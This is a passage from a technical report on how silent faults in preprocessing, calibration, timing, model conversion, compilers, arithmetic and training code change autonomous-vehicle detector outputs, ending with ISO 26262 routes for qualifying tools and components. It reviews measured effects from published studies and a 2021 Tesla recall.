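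Shocher (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*, shows that halving an image twice with common methods generally doesn't give the same pixels as reducing it to a quarter in one step. A maker who moves part of the shrinking into the camera to save bandwidth therefore changes the detector's input, even though its dimensions are the same.

### Normalisation

Networks usually take pixel values as decimals instead of whole numbers from 0 to 255. If a network trained on values from 0 to 1 receives the original pixels, its inputs are 255 times too large. The output is usually nonsense on every frame, so someone finds the fault quickly. Dividing by 255 twice makes the inputs 255 times too small, which produces an almost black image.

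A smaller mismatch is harder to find. Suppose the network was trained with black as −1 and white as 1, but the code supplies black as 0 and white as 1. Black now has the value that mid-grey had in training, and the image has half the correct contrast. The detector still recognises many objects, so it appears to work, but poorly. If the code instead scales each frame by its own spread of brightness, a uniform frame can cause a division by zero and produce a not-a-number value.

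### How much accuracy the mismatches cost

In *ML-EXray*, Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues (2021) introduced such faults one at a time into image-classification apps on two Android phones. A different resizing function changed accuracy by 1–3%. The wrong colour order lowered it by 7–19%, the wrong numerical range by up to 20%, and rotating the image 90 degrees by 21–39%. None of these faults caused a run-time error.

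Object detectors were less affected in the same study. The wrong colour order or range lowered their mean average precision (mAP) by up to 4%, and a different resizing function changed it by only 0.1%. mAP is a score out of 100 that rises when a detector finds objects and falls when it makes false detections.

*SysNoise* (2023) covers more than 20 models, each trained with one fixed set of tools and tested with others. One is Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, which originally scored 37.4 mAP with a medium-sized network inside it. Changing the decoder barely lowered that score, and changing the colour conversion lowered it by 0.1 points. Changing the resizing method lowered it by 1.1 points on average and 3.2 at worst. The study's largest loss, 10.7 points, comes from combining all the differences it tested, including several inside the network and in the calculation of the final boxes.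 The preprocessing differences, measured one at a time, add up to about 3.3 points at most.

For preprocessing, these results establish the first of the two TIGARS claims, that ordinary code outside a trained model can greatly change the model's output. They don't show how often such mismatches occur in road vehicles, since the researchers introduced them deliberately and used general photographs. The results also give some indirect support to the second claim, that the effects are unusually hard to predict. Changing the resizing function lowered the detectors' scores by 0.1% in one study and by up to 3.2 points in the other, so an engineer can't safely assume that a figure measured on one model applies to another. But neither study compared these effects with those of the same fault on conventional code.

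A fairly easy way to reduce the effect of resizing differences is to choose a resizing method at random for each training step. *SysNoise* reports that a classifier trained with a single method had accuracy ranging from 72.1% to 76.6% across six methods, and that random selection narrowed the range to 75.8% to 76.4%. General techniques for making models robust helped much less, and training on images designed to fool the model worsened the accuracy losses from decoding and resizing.

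### Calibration

A detector outputs a box in the image, which the vehicle must convert into a position on the road. The conversion uses the camera's height and angles, which engineers measure and store in a calibration file. If the camera has since turned half a degree to one side, the calculated position of an object 60 metres away shifts sideways by 60 × tan(0.5°), or about 0.5 metres. That can be enough to place a pedestrian in the lane when they are on the kerb, or on the kerb when they are in the lane.

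A half-degree tilt up or down can be worse. One simple method estimates an object's distance from the angle at which the camera sees the point where the object touches a flat road. A camera 1.5 metres above the road sees a point 60 metres away at 1.43 degrees below the horizontal. If the tilt makes this angle appear to be 0.93 degrees, the calculated distance is 92 metres, and at 1.93 degrees it is 44 metres. The image is clear and the detector's box is correct in every case.

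The cause may be mechanical, or it may be software that loads a default file or another vehicle's file. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) notes that bumps and vibration constantly shift a camera's position relative to the vehicle, and argues that recalibrating on the move cannot prevent this.

### Timestamps and late messages

At a closing speed of 30 metres per second, a frame that is 100 milliseconds old shows an object 3 metres farther away than it is. The planner can use the frame's age to correct for this. But if the camera driver timestamps the frame on arrival instead of at capture, the calculated age leaves out any delay before arrival, and the planner can't correct for that delay.

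Even a correct timestamp gives a single time for data collected over an interval. Many cameras read an image row by row, and at 25 microseconds per row, a figure from one robotaxi fleet, 1080 rows take 27 ms. A spinning lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, collects its points over 100 ms if it turns ten times a second. *CATS-V2V* (2025), a dataset recorded by several vehicles, therefore matches each camera to the part of the lidar's turn that covers the same view, instead of pairing whole scans and frames by their nearest timestamps. For a roadside installation with three cameras, *Hardware-triggered Time Synchronization of Roadside Multi-lidar, Multi-camera Measurement System* (2026) reports that the best alignment with the lidar required offsets of 30, 50 and 65 ms. A single correction for all three cameras would have been wrong for at least two of them.

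Programs exchange messages through *middleware*, which copies data from the program that produces it to those that need it. Haque and colleagues cite comparisons in which ROS 2, the open-source middleware used by the Autoware driving system, had variable delays under heavy load, while Apollo's own middleware was faster and more predictable. A busy intersection can create such a load because more objects mean more work for every program.

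ROS 2 has a standard tool that pairs camera and lidar messages if their timestamps are close enough. In one laboratory set-up, the permitted difference was 100 ms. At 30 metres per second, that tolerance alone allows an error of 3 metres, and the tool does not check whether the two messages show the same scene. Middleware can also drop messages when a queue is full or when developers have chosen speed over guaranteed delivery. If the receiving program then reuses its last frame, the detector's input is one frame late, whereas if it waits for a new one, the whole vehicle reacts late.

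### Measured effects of late sensor data

*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) describes DejaVu, a laboratory attack that delays camera or lidar data without altering its contents. For MVXNet, a detector that combines both sensors, delaying the lidar by one frame (about 100 ms) cut the mAP for cars from 84.1 to 9.7, while delaying the camera had almost no effect. In the same study, a tracker depended more on the camera, and a three-frame camera delay cut its accuracy score by 73%.

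They also replayed old lidar data in a simulation of Autoware. In one run, the simulated vehicle hit an oncoming truck that it had failed to detect, and in another it braked for a vehicle that was no longer there. The old data led to dangerous driving in these runs, but an attacker chose the timing, and the team did not test a physical vehicle.

In *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness*, Fan, Zuo and colleagues (2025) at the robotaxi company Zoox examined a 30-minute log from one of the company's vehicles, recorded in a busy scene to strain the system. Some camera and lidar data had arrived a frame late, though no attacker was involved. When they tested a detector on data in which the camera was always 100 ms late, the share of pedestrians it found fell from 37.6% to 5.7%, and the share of cars from 74.5% to 45.6%.

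Removing the camera data gave 37.5% for pedestrians, so late camera data was much worse than none. Artificially delaying a small proportion of the training data brought the figure with late camera data back up to 34.4%. Fan and colleagues recommend using data that is up to perhaps 150 ms late and discarding anything later.

The Zoox detector is sensitive to the camera and MVXNet is not, so the detector's design matters. In *Sensor Fusion Desynchronization Attacks*, Finkenzeller, Roberts and colleagues tested four designs with delays of 200 ms or more. While the vehicle turned left past parked cars, a 200 ms lidar delay cut the share of cars found from 98% to 1% with one detector, but only from 94% to 91% with another, VirConv-L. They attribute VirConv-L's resilience to combining the sensors' data early, but this is hard to confirm with only one detector for each design. VirConv-L still found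 85% of the cars when the lidar data was 1.6 seconds old and about 13 metres out of place, so it must have been taking positions almost entirely from its other input.

Part of the collapse in these scores comes from how researchers count detections. Finkenzeller and colleagues accept a detection only if the predicted and true boxes overlap by more than half of their combined volume. A car 4 metres long fails this test if its predicted box is shifted 1.33 metres along its length, which a 200 ms delay produces at a relative speed of only 24 km/h. A car counted as missed may therefore have been detected but placed a metre and a half from its true position, which is still a serious error but a different one from not detecting the car at all. Their scores sometimes rose as the delay grew, because another car had moved into the place where the late sensor still showed the first.

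Kuhse, Günzel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Sets for Sensor Fusion Against Temporal Misalignment*, measured position errors by comparing a system's misaligned results with its perfectly aligned ones. With misalignments of up to 100 ms, object positions were off by 0.25 metres on average and 3.5 metres at worst. They also simulated an 8.5-minute drive in which the timing of each sensor varied randomly by up to 25 ms. The average error was 0.12 metres, and it rose to 0.67 metres when they added a shared clock drift of 10 ms every 30 seconds.

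A shared clock drift is hard to detect because the sensors' timestamps are wrong but still match each other. A check that compares camera and lidar data would show nothing unusual, so the vehicle would need an independent clock to detect the error.

### Why ordinary tests miss these faults

Software tests usually look for crashes, error messages and outputs of the wrong shape. A washed-out or outdated frame causes none of these, since it has the right number of pixels and every value is in the allowed range. An input-checking wrapper could reject pixel values that are 255 times too large, but it would accept an outdated image of the street.

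Developers also tend to measure a model's accuracy with the training code, which reads saved images and doesn't run the vehicle's camera driver, resizer or middleware. Testing the complete vehicle helps only if the conditions expose the fault. For example, a delay in delivering images doesn't change the picture the model receives when the camera is pointed at a motionless test chart.

Averages also hide faults. Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 images, a new resizing library makes the detector wrong on 60 it used to get right and right on 50 it used to get wrong. Accuracy falls by only one percentage point, although 110 results have changed. If the 60 new errors all involve distant stop signs, the drop matters a great deal.

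When someone notices a loss in performance, they can easily mistake a fault in image preprocessing for a fault in the model. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) gives a medical example. A model trained on hospital ultrasound images had an average error of 49.5 mm on images from a cheap handheld probe. Much of this error came from resizing that distorted the images' proportions. Letterboxing the same images for the same trained models reduced the error to 16.6 mm. The new device did cause a loss, but the resizing made it look about three times as large.

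A vehicle team may respond to lost accuracy by collecting more data and retraining the detector. If the new data passes through the faulty library code, the detector learns to compensate for the fault, and accuracy recovers. The detector then depends on the fault, so an engineer who later corrects the library will make it less accurate.

### Comparing with a reference pipeline

A *reference pipeline* is a second, trusted version of the processing chain, usually built from the training code. An engineer records a frame as early in the chain as possible, runs it through both versions, and saves the result after each step. The engineer then examines the first step where the results differ by more than expected. If the inputs to the network match but the outputs don't, the fault is in the program or hardware that runs the network.

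Exchanging inputs between the two versions separates the causes further. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Code that prepared the image | Computer that ran the network | Stop signs found out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Workstation | 95 |
| Training code | Vehicle | 94 |
| Vehicle code | Workstation | 81 |
| Vehicle code | Vehicle | 80 |

The loss follows the vehicle's image preparation, whichever computer runs the network. Retraining would be the wrong response.

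Qiu and colleagues built a tool that automates much of this. It logs the values at each step and calculates how far they differ from the reference, relative to their normal range. Developers can add tests for particular causes. For example, if the two images differ but match after swapping red and blue, the colour order is wrong. Basic logging added at most 3 ms per frame on a phone. They report that engineers without such a tool took weeks or even months to find these faults.

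The comparison can locate a fault before anyone fully understands it. *Embedded Bi-Temporal Building Damage Assessment for On-Board Data Reduction* (2026) describes a model that compares images from before and after a disaster. The model lost 3.24 points of mAP when the developers moved it to a small Nvidia computer. Its results diverged from the reference at one operation, which shifts one image's features to line up with the other's. Models without this operation were unaffected. This points to the operation rather than to lower numerical precision, which was a natural suspect. The developers suspect that the two implementations disagree about pixel positions or image borders by a fraction of a grid cell. They had not fixed the fault when they published.

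Two correct decoders may disagree slightly on many pixels, so an engineer has to decide how large a difference to accept. An average over the frame is a poor guide because a one-pixel shift barely changes a plain road surface but changes every edge, and the detector depends on edges. The engineer learns more by looking at where the differences are and checking whether they change any detections.

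The reference can also be wrong. If both versions use the same faulty library, the comparison will show no difference. Qiu and colleagues found that app developers often had no reference and had to write one themselves, sometimes with the same mistaken assumptions about the model's input. In the example vehicle, the comparison can start only where the camera driver delivers a frame, because the maker has neither the driver's source code nor the camera's raw readings.

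Replaying a recording won't reveal a wrong timestamp or a turned camera either, because both versions receive the same wrong values. Finding these faults requires a comparison with the physical world. An engineer can place targets at measured positions and check where the vehicle locates them. To check the timestamps, the engineer can flash a light in front of the camera at a known time and compare that time with the timestamp on the frame that shows the flash.

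## Tracing faults that change what the model computes

Suppose the comparison with a reference pipeline shows that the example vehicle's detector receives exactly the right pixels but outputs different boxes. If the weights file also has the right hash, the fault is in the software or hardware that does the calculation.

A *framework*, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, loads the weights of the detector's neural network and supplies the network's mathematical operations. A converter translates the network into a format for the vehicle's computer. A compiler turns it into *kernels*, small GPU programs that each perform one operation on many numbers at once, and a scheduler decides when they run. Any of these components can change the detector's output even if nothing went wrong in training.

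### Loading the weights

*Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) describes a fault in Keras, TensorFlow's main programming interface. A user trained a small network to 100% accuracy. When the user saved the network and immediately reloaded it, its accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing between the two possible answers. Keras had altered the weights while reloading them, without showing an error message. Checking the hash of a weights file does not protect against a program that changes the weights after reading them.

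Tambon and colleagues went through 1,168 closed bug reports on Keras and found 77 reproducible bugs that were silent in this sense. About 30% of the 77 caused wrong calculations, and 13% involved saving or loading. Another 20% only displayed something wrongly, such as a progress bar hundreds of thousands of characters long, so a silent bug isn't necessarily dangerous.

The program that calls the framework can also load correct weights wrongly. PyTorch matches weights to layers by name. It has a lenient mode, useful for reusing part of a published network, that skips names that don't match. If a developer has renamed a layer, this mode leaves it with its random starting values.

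Labels need the same care, because a detector outputs a class number and ordinary code looks up its name in a list. In COCO, a dataset used to train many published detectors, a stop sign is number 13 in the original numbering. Many programs use a shorter numbering, in which 13 is a bench. A vehicle that combines weights from one source with a list from another could detect every stop sign and report each one as a bench.

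### Conversion to 8-bit numbers

Developers usually train a network with 32-bit numbers and often convert it to 8-bit integers for the vehicle, which saves memory and time. An 8-bit integer can take only 256 values. If a layer's outputs lie between 0 and 10, each step is about 0.04, so 2.00 and 2.01 become the same number. The converter typically finds the range by running the network on a few hundred sample images, a step called calibration. If none of those images shows low sun, and low sun later produces an output of 14, the converted network reduces that output to 10.

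The newest measurements are in Rane's *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026). Rane converted four image classifiers and a text classifier with the documented settings of four common converters, including Nvidia's TensorRT, and compared every decision with the original network's. Rane tested each image classifier on 7,854 images. All 34 strictly 32-bit conversions reproduced every decision, but the 8-bit ones did not. The table shows some of the results for images.

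| Network | Converter | Decisions changed | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ONNX Runtime | 4.07% | −0.15 |
| ResNet-50 | LiteRT | 2.42% | −0.42 |
| DeiT | LiteRT | 3.65% | −0.06 |
| ResNet-50 | TensorRT | 8.11% | −1.86 |
| MobileNetV3 | ExecuTorch | 10.19% | −2.57 |
| EfficientNet | TensorRT | 98.13% | −84.25 |

Any accuracy test would catch the last conversion, but most would pass the first three. The conversion in the first row corrected 102 of the original network's errors and introduced 114 new ones, so the total rose by only 12. About 100 more decisions changed from one wrong answer to another.

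Where accuracy held up, most of the decisions that changed had been close ones for the original network. In a typical case, the original network gave "golden retriever" a probability of 0.14 and "cocker spaniel" 0.12, and the converted network chose the spaniel. Such changes could still matter in a vehicle, because a distant or half-hidden pedestrian is probably a close decision too. Rane did not test detectors, so the percentages may not apply to them.

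These results bear on the second TIGARS claim, that faults in supporting components have unusually unpredictable effects on models. An engineer can predict roughly which images an accurate conversion will affect, but not how it will affect them. Two builds of the same network with the same converter disagreed on 3.44% of images only because Rane had calibrated them with different sets of 256 images. The changes came from more than one kind of operation, since restoring any single kind to full precision repaired at most 61% of them.

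The maker therefore needs to store the calibration images with the converted model, and to compare individual decisions as well as accuracy. Rane compared decisions on only 200 training images, selected before conversion as those on which the original network was closest to changing its decision. At least one of these decisions changed in each of the 40 image-classifier builds that altered 0.5% or more of decisions on the full test set, and none changed in the exact conversions. The same check with 200 random images detected 95% of the faulty builds.

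The phrase "strictly 32-bit" matters because TensorRT may by default use a shortened number format called TF32 in its 32-bit builds, which changed nine of MobileNetV3's 7,854 decisions. In an earlier study of Android phones, Qiu and colleagues found that even 32-bit conversions could lose 1–2% in accuracy, and that an 8-bit MobileNetV3 scored 0%, with invalid or constant output. Rane ran the phone software on desktop processors and gave every converter identical pixels, which may explain some of the difference. The software had also had five years to improve.

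### Conversion between frameworks

A maker may also convert a model from one framework to another, for instance when the published weights are in TensorFlow but the maker's code uses PyTorch. *Fault Localization for Buggy Deep Learning Framework Conversions in Image Recognition* (2023) describes converting three well-known image networks among four frameworks. Some of the converted models crashed, and in others up to 72% of labels differed from the original model's. *FetaFix* (Louloudakis, Gibson and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that locates and repairs such faults automatically.

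Many conversions go through ONNX, a common format for neural networks. Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues (2023), in *Interoperability in Deep Learning*, examined 200 closed bug reports on two ONNX converters. In 33% of them, the converter produced a model that ran but gave wrong results. They also converted models themselves, and 20 of 1,605 published models (about 1%) behaved incorrectly, compared with 9% of randomly generated networks.

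The 1% is hard to interpret. It may include harmless differences, because Jajal and colleagues counted a model as incorrect if any output differed by 10⁻⁷ or more, a threshold far too small to move a bounding box. It may also miss faults that appear only with unusual values, because they ran the published models on the sample inputs that came with them. Their results do suggest that a standard network is less risky for a maker than one that combines operations in a new way.

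### Compilers that produce wrong code

A compiler for neural networks merges operations, reorders them and removes those it identifies as unnecessary. *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* (2026) gives an example in which this changes a program's result. The program converts scores into probabilities, adds them up and rounds the sum down to a whole number. Probabilities sum to 1, so PyTorch's compiler replaced the sum with exactly 1. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the sum can come to 0.9999999, which rounds down to 0. The compiled program then returns 1 where the program that the developers tested returns 0.

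Some compiler faults appear only after several runs. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, show a small model that should output 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 in six successive runs. The compiled version output 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5, because the compiler reused old code without checking whether the model's internal counter had changed. A vehicle runs its detector many times a second, so it could encounter this kind of fault, but most automatic testing tools run a compiled model only once and cannot find it.

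Li and colleagues collected 116 silent bugs of this kind in PyTorch's compiler and evaluated five leading testing tools on a benchmark of such bugs. Together, the tools found 33.8% of the bugs in the benchmark.

Other teams have counted how many compiler bugs are silent. *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers bugs in the first stage of PyTorch's compiler, which translates Python code into a graph of operations. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) reports bugs found by a new testing tool. A larger study by Shen and colleagues (2021), whose figures Li and colleagues quote, covered three other compilers.

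| Study | Bugs examined | Silently wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 575 in three compilers | 151 (26%) |
| Jajal and colleagues | 200 in two ONNX converters | 65 (33%) |
| *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* | 42 confirmed bugs | 6 (14%) |
| Li and colleagues | 138 high-priority bugs in PyTorch's compiler | 57 (41%) |
| Yuan and colleagues | 123 in the first stage of PyTorch's compiler | 28 (23%) |
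| *Pattern-Guided Graph Synthesis for Suppressing Known Defects in DL Compiler Fuzzing* | 25 in three compilers | 10 (40%) |

These percentages describe known bugs, so they don't show how often a compiler compiles a real network incorrectly. Users notice crashes much more easily than slightly wrong numbers, so studies of bug reports probably underestimate the share of silent bugs. Li and colleagues' 41% may overestimate the share among all bugs, since it covers only those that PyTorch's developers marked as urgent. The two PyTorch studies also cover overlapping periods and may count some of the same bugs.

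Many of these bugs are in open-source compilers, whose bug reports are public. A vehicle is at least as likely to use TensorRT, much of which is closed. *NNSmith* (2022) describes a tool that tests compilers with randomly generated networks. The tool found four bugs in the way TensorRT transforms networks, compared with 29 in the open-source compiler TVM. TensorRT's lower count may reflect better code or less testing. A smaller supplier's compiler may have been tested even less. *Effective Random Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2023) lists several wrong-output bugs in the compiler of the Chinese chip company Sophgo. In one, the code reserved memory for a multiplication without setting the size.

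### How a not-a-number value spreads

Numerical faults typically produce infinity or a not-a-number value (NaN). They are common in this field, and *An Empirical Study on Numerical Bugs in Deep Learning Programs* draws on 400 of them.

Any sum or product that includes a NaN is also NaN, even NaN × 0. A 3 × 3 convolution, the basic operation of many image networks, calculates each output from a 3 × 3 block of inputs, so one NaN pixel makes a 3 × 3 region of outputs NaN. The next convolution extends the region by one position on every side, to 5 × 5. After *n* convolutions it is 2*n* + 1 positions wide, so ten convolutions turn a single NaN pixel into a region of 21 × 21, or 441 positions. If the network also shrinks the image, as most detectors do, the region covers even more of the scene.

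Between convolutions, many networks apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Programmers can write it in several ways that give the same result for every ordinary number but not for NaN, because any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false.

| How the program calculates ReLU | Result for NaN |
|---|---|
| If *x* > 0, return *x*; otherwise return 0 | 0 |
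| If *x* < 0, return 0; otherwise return *x* | NaN |
| The C function `fmax(x, 0)` | 0 |
| NumPy's `maximum(x, 0)` or PyTorch's `relu(x)` | NaN |

The versions that return 0 stop the NaN from spreading, but they leave a small patch of false zeros, which later layers may treat as plain background. They also remove the one clear sign of the fault, so a developer who moves the network from PyTorch to a runtime with one of these versions may see the NaN disappear and conclude that the fault has gone.

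If the NaN reaches the end of the network, the next step is usually a score threshold. Code that keeps detections scoring above 0.5 will drop one whose score is NaN, because the comparison is false. A pedestrian in the affected region will then be missing from the output, with no error message. Code that discards detections scoring below 0.5 will instead keep the detection, possibly with NaN coordinates. The planner may then fail to brake, because comparing a NaN distance with the braking distance also returns false.

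### A flipped bit in a weight

A stray particle or a program that writes to the wrong address can flip a bit in memory. The effect depends heavily on which bit changes. A 32-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent *E* and 23 for the fraction, and its magnitude is normally 2^(*E* − 127) × (1 + fraction). For 0.5, the exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary, and the fraction is zero.

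| Bit that flips | New value of a weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | About 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second-highest exponent bit | About 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | About 0.50000006 |

Flipping the highest exponent bit changes *E* from 126 to 254, which makes the weight 2¹²⁷. The largest number the format can hold is about twice that, so the next multiplication may well produce infinity. Infinity minus infinity is NaN, which can spread as described above. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes the weight by about 6 × 10⁻⁸ and will almost never matter.

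Storing a weight as an 8-bit integer limits the damage from a single bit flip. If the integer 64 stands for 0.5, the worst flip turns it into −64, or −0.5. This may still change a detection, but it can't overflow the whole network.

A weight with a flipped bit stays wrong in every frame until the program reloads the weights, while a pixel with a flipped bit affects one frame or a few. Many GPUs can use error-correcting memory, which repairs any single flipped bit in a stored word. It does not protect against an error inside the arithmetic circuits, or against software that deliberately stores a wrong value, which the memory then preserves. The table shows what happens to one number, and measuring how often the detector's boxes change requires fault-injection experiments on the whole detector.

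### GPU arithmetic, memory and timing

Even a correct GPU can give slightly different results from the training computer because rounding makes the order of additions matter. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 gives 100,000,000 because the format can't store the last digit. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas doing the subtraction first gives 1. GPU software often measures the speed of several kernels and picks the fastest for the machine, so two identical vehicles may add the same numbers in different orders. The effect is normally tiny. Among Rane's exact conversions, no raw score differed from the original by more than 0.0045.

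Memory faults can have larger effects. The main processor sends a camera frame to the GPU and continues with other work. If the camera driver writes the next frame into the same memory before the GPU has finished reading, the network may receive the top of one frame and the bottom of another. One missing instruction to wait can cause this fault, which may appear only when the computer is busy.

Some faults build up slowly. Tambon and colleagues describe a version of TensorFlow that used a little more memory with each call to an evaluation function. After 3,312 calls it was using 1,508 MB, while the previous version stayed at 176 MB and ran much faster. A vehicle with a fault like this could pass a ten-minute test but respond too slowly after an hour on the road.

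Timing matters most for networks that use several frames to estimate speed. If the frames should be a thirtieth of a second apart and one is missing, an object may appear to move twice as fast. If the network receives the frames in the wrong order, the object may appear to move backwards.

### Tesla's recall of October 2021

Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes a communication fault between two on-board chips that disturbed networks of this kind on public roads. The fault came from new firmware that Tesla released on 23 October 2021 to owners testing its Full Self-Driving (Beta) software. It occurred when a car woke from a standby mode in which one of the chips sleeps.

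The neural networks that process video on that chip could then run "less consistently than expected". With other vehicles nearby, this could produce negative speeds for detected objects, which could trigger false collision warnings and emergency braking.

Customers began to report false warnings and braking on Sunday morning. Tesla cancelled the update for cars that had not yet installed it. On the others, it switched off the two functions, restored older software, or both. By that evening its engineers could reproduce the fault reliably, and on Monday they began sending out a corrected version. The recall covered 11,728 vehicles. Tesla had received 39 customer reports that were or might be related, and it knew of no crashes or injuries.

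This is good evidence for the first TIGARS claim, that faults in supporting components change what models output. Tesla reproduced the fault and corrected it by repairing the link between the chips. The account is Tesla's own, and a human driver was responsible for each car, but the same chain of events could occur in a driverless vehicle. The case has little to do with uncertain origin, because Tesla lists itself as the component's manufacturer. The fault reached customers even though the company knew exactly where the software came from.

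It also gives some support to the claim about unpredictability. An engineer who knew that two chips might lose contact would probably expect late or missing detections. Negative speeds are less obvious, and Tesla does not explain how the irregular timing produced them.

### Faults in the training code

An engineer can find most of the faults described so far by comparing the vehicle with a reference pipeline. This comparison misses faults in training code because they end up in the weights. The vehicle runs the faulty weights correctly, and a reference pipeline with the same weights outputs the same wrong boxes.

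The *data loader*, which reads images and pairs them with their labels, is a common place for such faults. Suppose it sorts image files alphabetically, so that "frame10" comes before "frame2", while the label file is in numerical order. Most images then get another image's labels. This is easy to notice if it affects the whole dataset, because the detector learns almost nothing, but if it affects only one folder of night-time images, the detector seems to be poor at night and the fault is easy to miss.

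*Augmentation* randomly alters training images to add variety. One common step mirrors an image from left to right. If a pedestrian's bounding box spans pixels 100 to 160 of a 640-pixel-wide image, it should span pixels 480 to 540 after mirroring. If the code mirrors the image but not the box, it trains the detector to find a pedestrian on an empty stretch of road.

The loss code calculates how wrong the model's answers are, and the optimizer uses this loss to adjust the weights. Tambon and colleagues describe a Keras bug that averaged losses incorrectly. For a group of two images with an average loss of 10 and a group of one image with a loss of 9, Keras displayed an average of 9.5 instead of 9.67. The bug did not affect how Keras adjusted the weights, but developers often use the displayed loss to decide which version of a model to keep. Another bug did change the weights. When a user set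 the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, to zero, Keras kept adjusting a value that should have stayed fixed.

Compilers can also cause training faults. Li and colleagues cite a bug in PyTorch's compiler that stopped the language model OLMo from training properly. The developers noticed the problem because the results got dramatically worse. They might have mistaken a milder fault for a bad choice of settings.

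Fixing the random seed, the starting number for a random number generator, should let a developer repeat a training run and look for the cause of a difference. Li and colleagues found bugs that undermine this. In one, the compiler removed an operation that changes the generator's state because it seemed to have no effect on the result. In another, the compiled model drew different random numbers than the original model did. Older versions of PyTorch could also give several data-loading processes the same NumPy seed, so they all produced the same "random" alterations and the model saw less variety than its developers intended.

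In *How Do Injected Bugs Affect Deep Learning?*, researchers deliberately put bugs into deep-learning programs. More than half of the faulty versions produced no observable error. The bugs typically lowered accuracy and lengthened training, but mostly by too little to notice. Correct training runs with different seeds also differ slightly, so a developer could mistake the effects of a bug for normal variation.

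Tools that diagnose training faults from data collected during a training run can help, but not always on new code. *Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* (2026) reports that adding measurements from the optimizer raised one detection score from 0.899 to 0.971 on programs the tool had already seen, but lowered it from 0.826 to 0.782 on unfamiliar programs. A vehicle maker's private training code would also be unfamiliar to the tool.

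Simple tests with known answers are often more useful. A developer can draw the bounding boxes on a few hundred augmented images and check them by eye. To test the loss code, the developer can change one weight slightly and compare the resulting change in loss with the change predicted by the framework's gradient. If a network can't memorize ten images, its training code almost certainly has a fault.

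### Confidence in software tools

ISO 26262 has a procedure for deciding how far engineers may rely on a software tool. The procedure applies to PyTorch when engineers use it to train the detector on a workstation. Any part of PyTorch that also runs in the vehicle is a software component, subject to the requirements for components.

Engineers first consider whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product, or fail to detect one. If so, they judge how likely they are to prevent or catch the malfunction. These two judgments determine the *tool confidence level* (TCL).

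| Could a malfunction affect safety? | Confidence of preventing or catching it | Level |
|---|---|---|
| No | Any | TCL1 |
| Yes | High | TCL1 |
| Yes | Medium | TCL2 |
| Yes | Low or unknown | TCL3 |

The name "tool confidence level" (TCL) is slightly misleading, since TCL3 demands the most work. A tool at TCL1 needs no further qualification. For TCL2 and TCL3, ISO 26262 offers four methods: showing a good record of past use, evaluating how the supplier developed the tool, validating the tool by testing, or using a tool whose developers followed a safety standard. For a TCL3 tool at ASIL C or D, it highly recommends the last two.

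This procedure suits a converter fairly well because the right answer is known: the converted network should make the same decisions as the original. If the maker compares the two on well-chosen images after every conversion, it can reasonably argue for high or medium confidence of catching a malfunction.

A training framework such as PyTorch is harder to classify, but TCL3 suits most training code better than TCL1. Thorough tests of every trained model may not reveal a fault in the framework. Nobody knows what the correct weights are, so a detector that misses some distant children because of a faulty data loader looks much like one that misses them because they are hard to see. These tests therefore give a maker only a weak argument for TCL1, although that classification would avoid a great deal of work.

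Qualifying the framework at that level is difficult. PyTorch's developers didn't follow a safety standard. PyTorch has an extensive record of use, but under ISO 26262 that record counts only if the version and the way of using the tool are comparable, and if someone has systematically recorded the malfunctions. PyTorch changes several times a year, and users tend not to report silent bugs because they don't notice them.

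Analysing the code instead is difficult because much of it is in Python. Bloomfield and colleagues found no formally based static analysis tools for Python, and advise organisations to consider rewriting safety-critical in-vehicle code in a language that such tools can verify. Rewriting a training framework would be a much larger job, and the new version would have no record of use.

Validation by testing is more realistic if the maker fixes one version of the framework, lists the operations that the detector's training uses, and writes known-answer tests for those alone. These operations will be a small fraction of what PyTorch offers. The maker then has to repeat the tests whenever it updates the framework, the compiler or the underlying GPU software.

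## Choosing a route to acceptance for components not built to the safety standard

The tool procedure covers PyTorch on a training workstation, but the example vehicle's resizing library, camera driver and operating system run in the vehicle as it drives. Developers of such software are normally expected to follow the ISO 26262 process from the first safety requirement to the last test. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the usual reason, that testing alone can't establish the quality of software.

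A maker needs a different justification to use a component developed in some other way. *Open Source for Safety-Critical Systems* (Ahmann, 2026) lists the options for open-source software from the viewpoint of ETAS, a German supplier of automotive software. The table shows the six main ones, most of which also apply to COTS products.

| Route | What the maker needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
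| Qualification under ISO 26262, part 8, clause 12 | A specification and tests that cover it | The component is large, or nobody can specify it |
| ISO/PAS 8926 | A classification, an impact analysis and extra work to fill gaps | Little is known about its development and it is too complex to check |
| Safety element out of context | A product developed to ISO 26262 for an assumed use | The vehicle doesn't match the assumptions |
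| IEC 61508 Route 3S | Safety evidence assembled after development | The maker can't get design information |
| Leaving the component at QM | Something else that can meet the safety requirement | Nothing else can, or the fault affects both |
| Proven in use | A very long record of the same component in comparable use | The component or its use has changed |

### Qualification under ISO 26262

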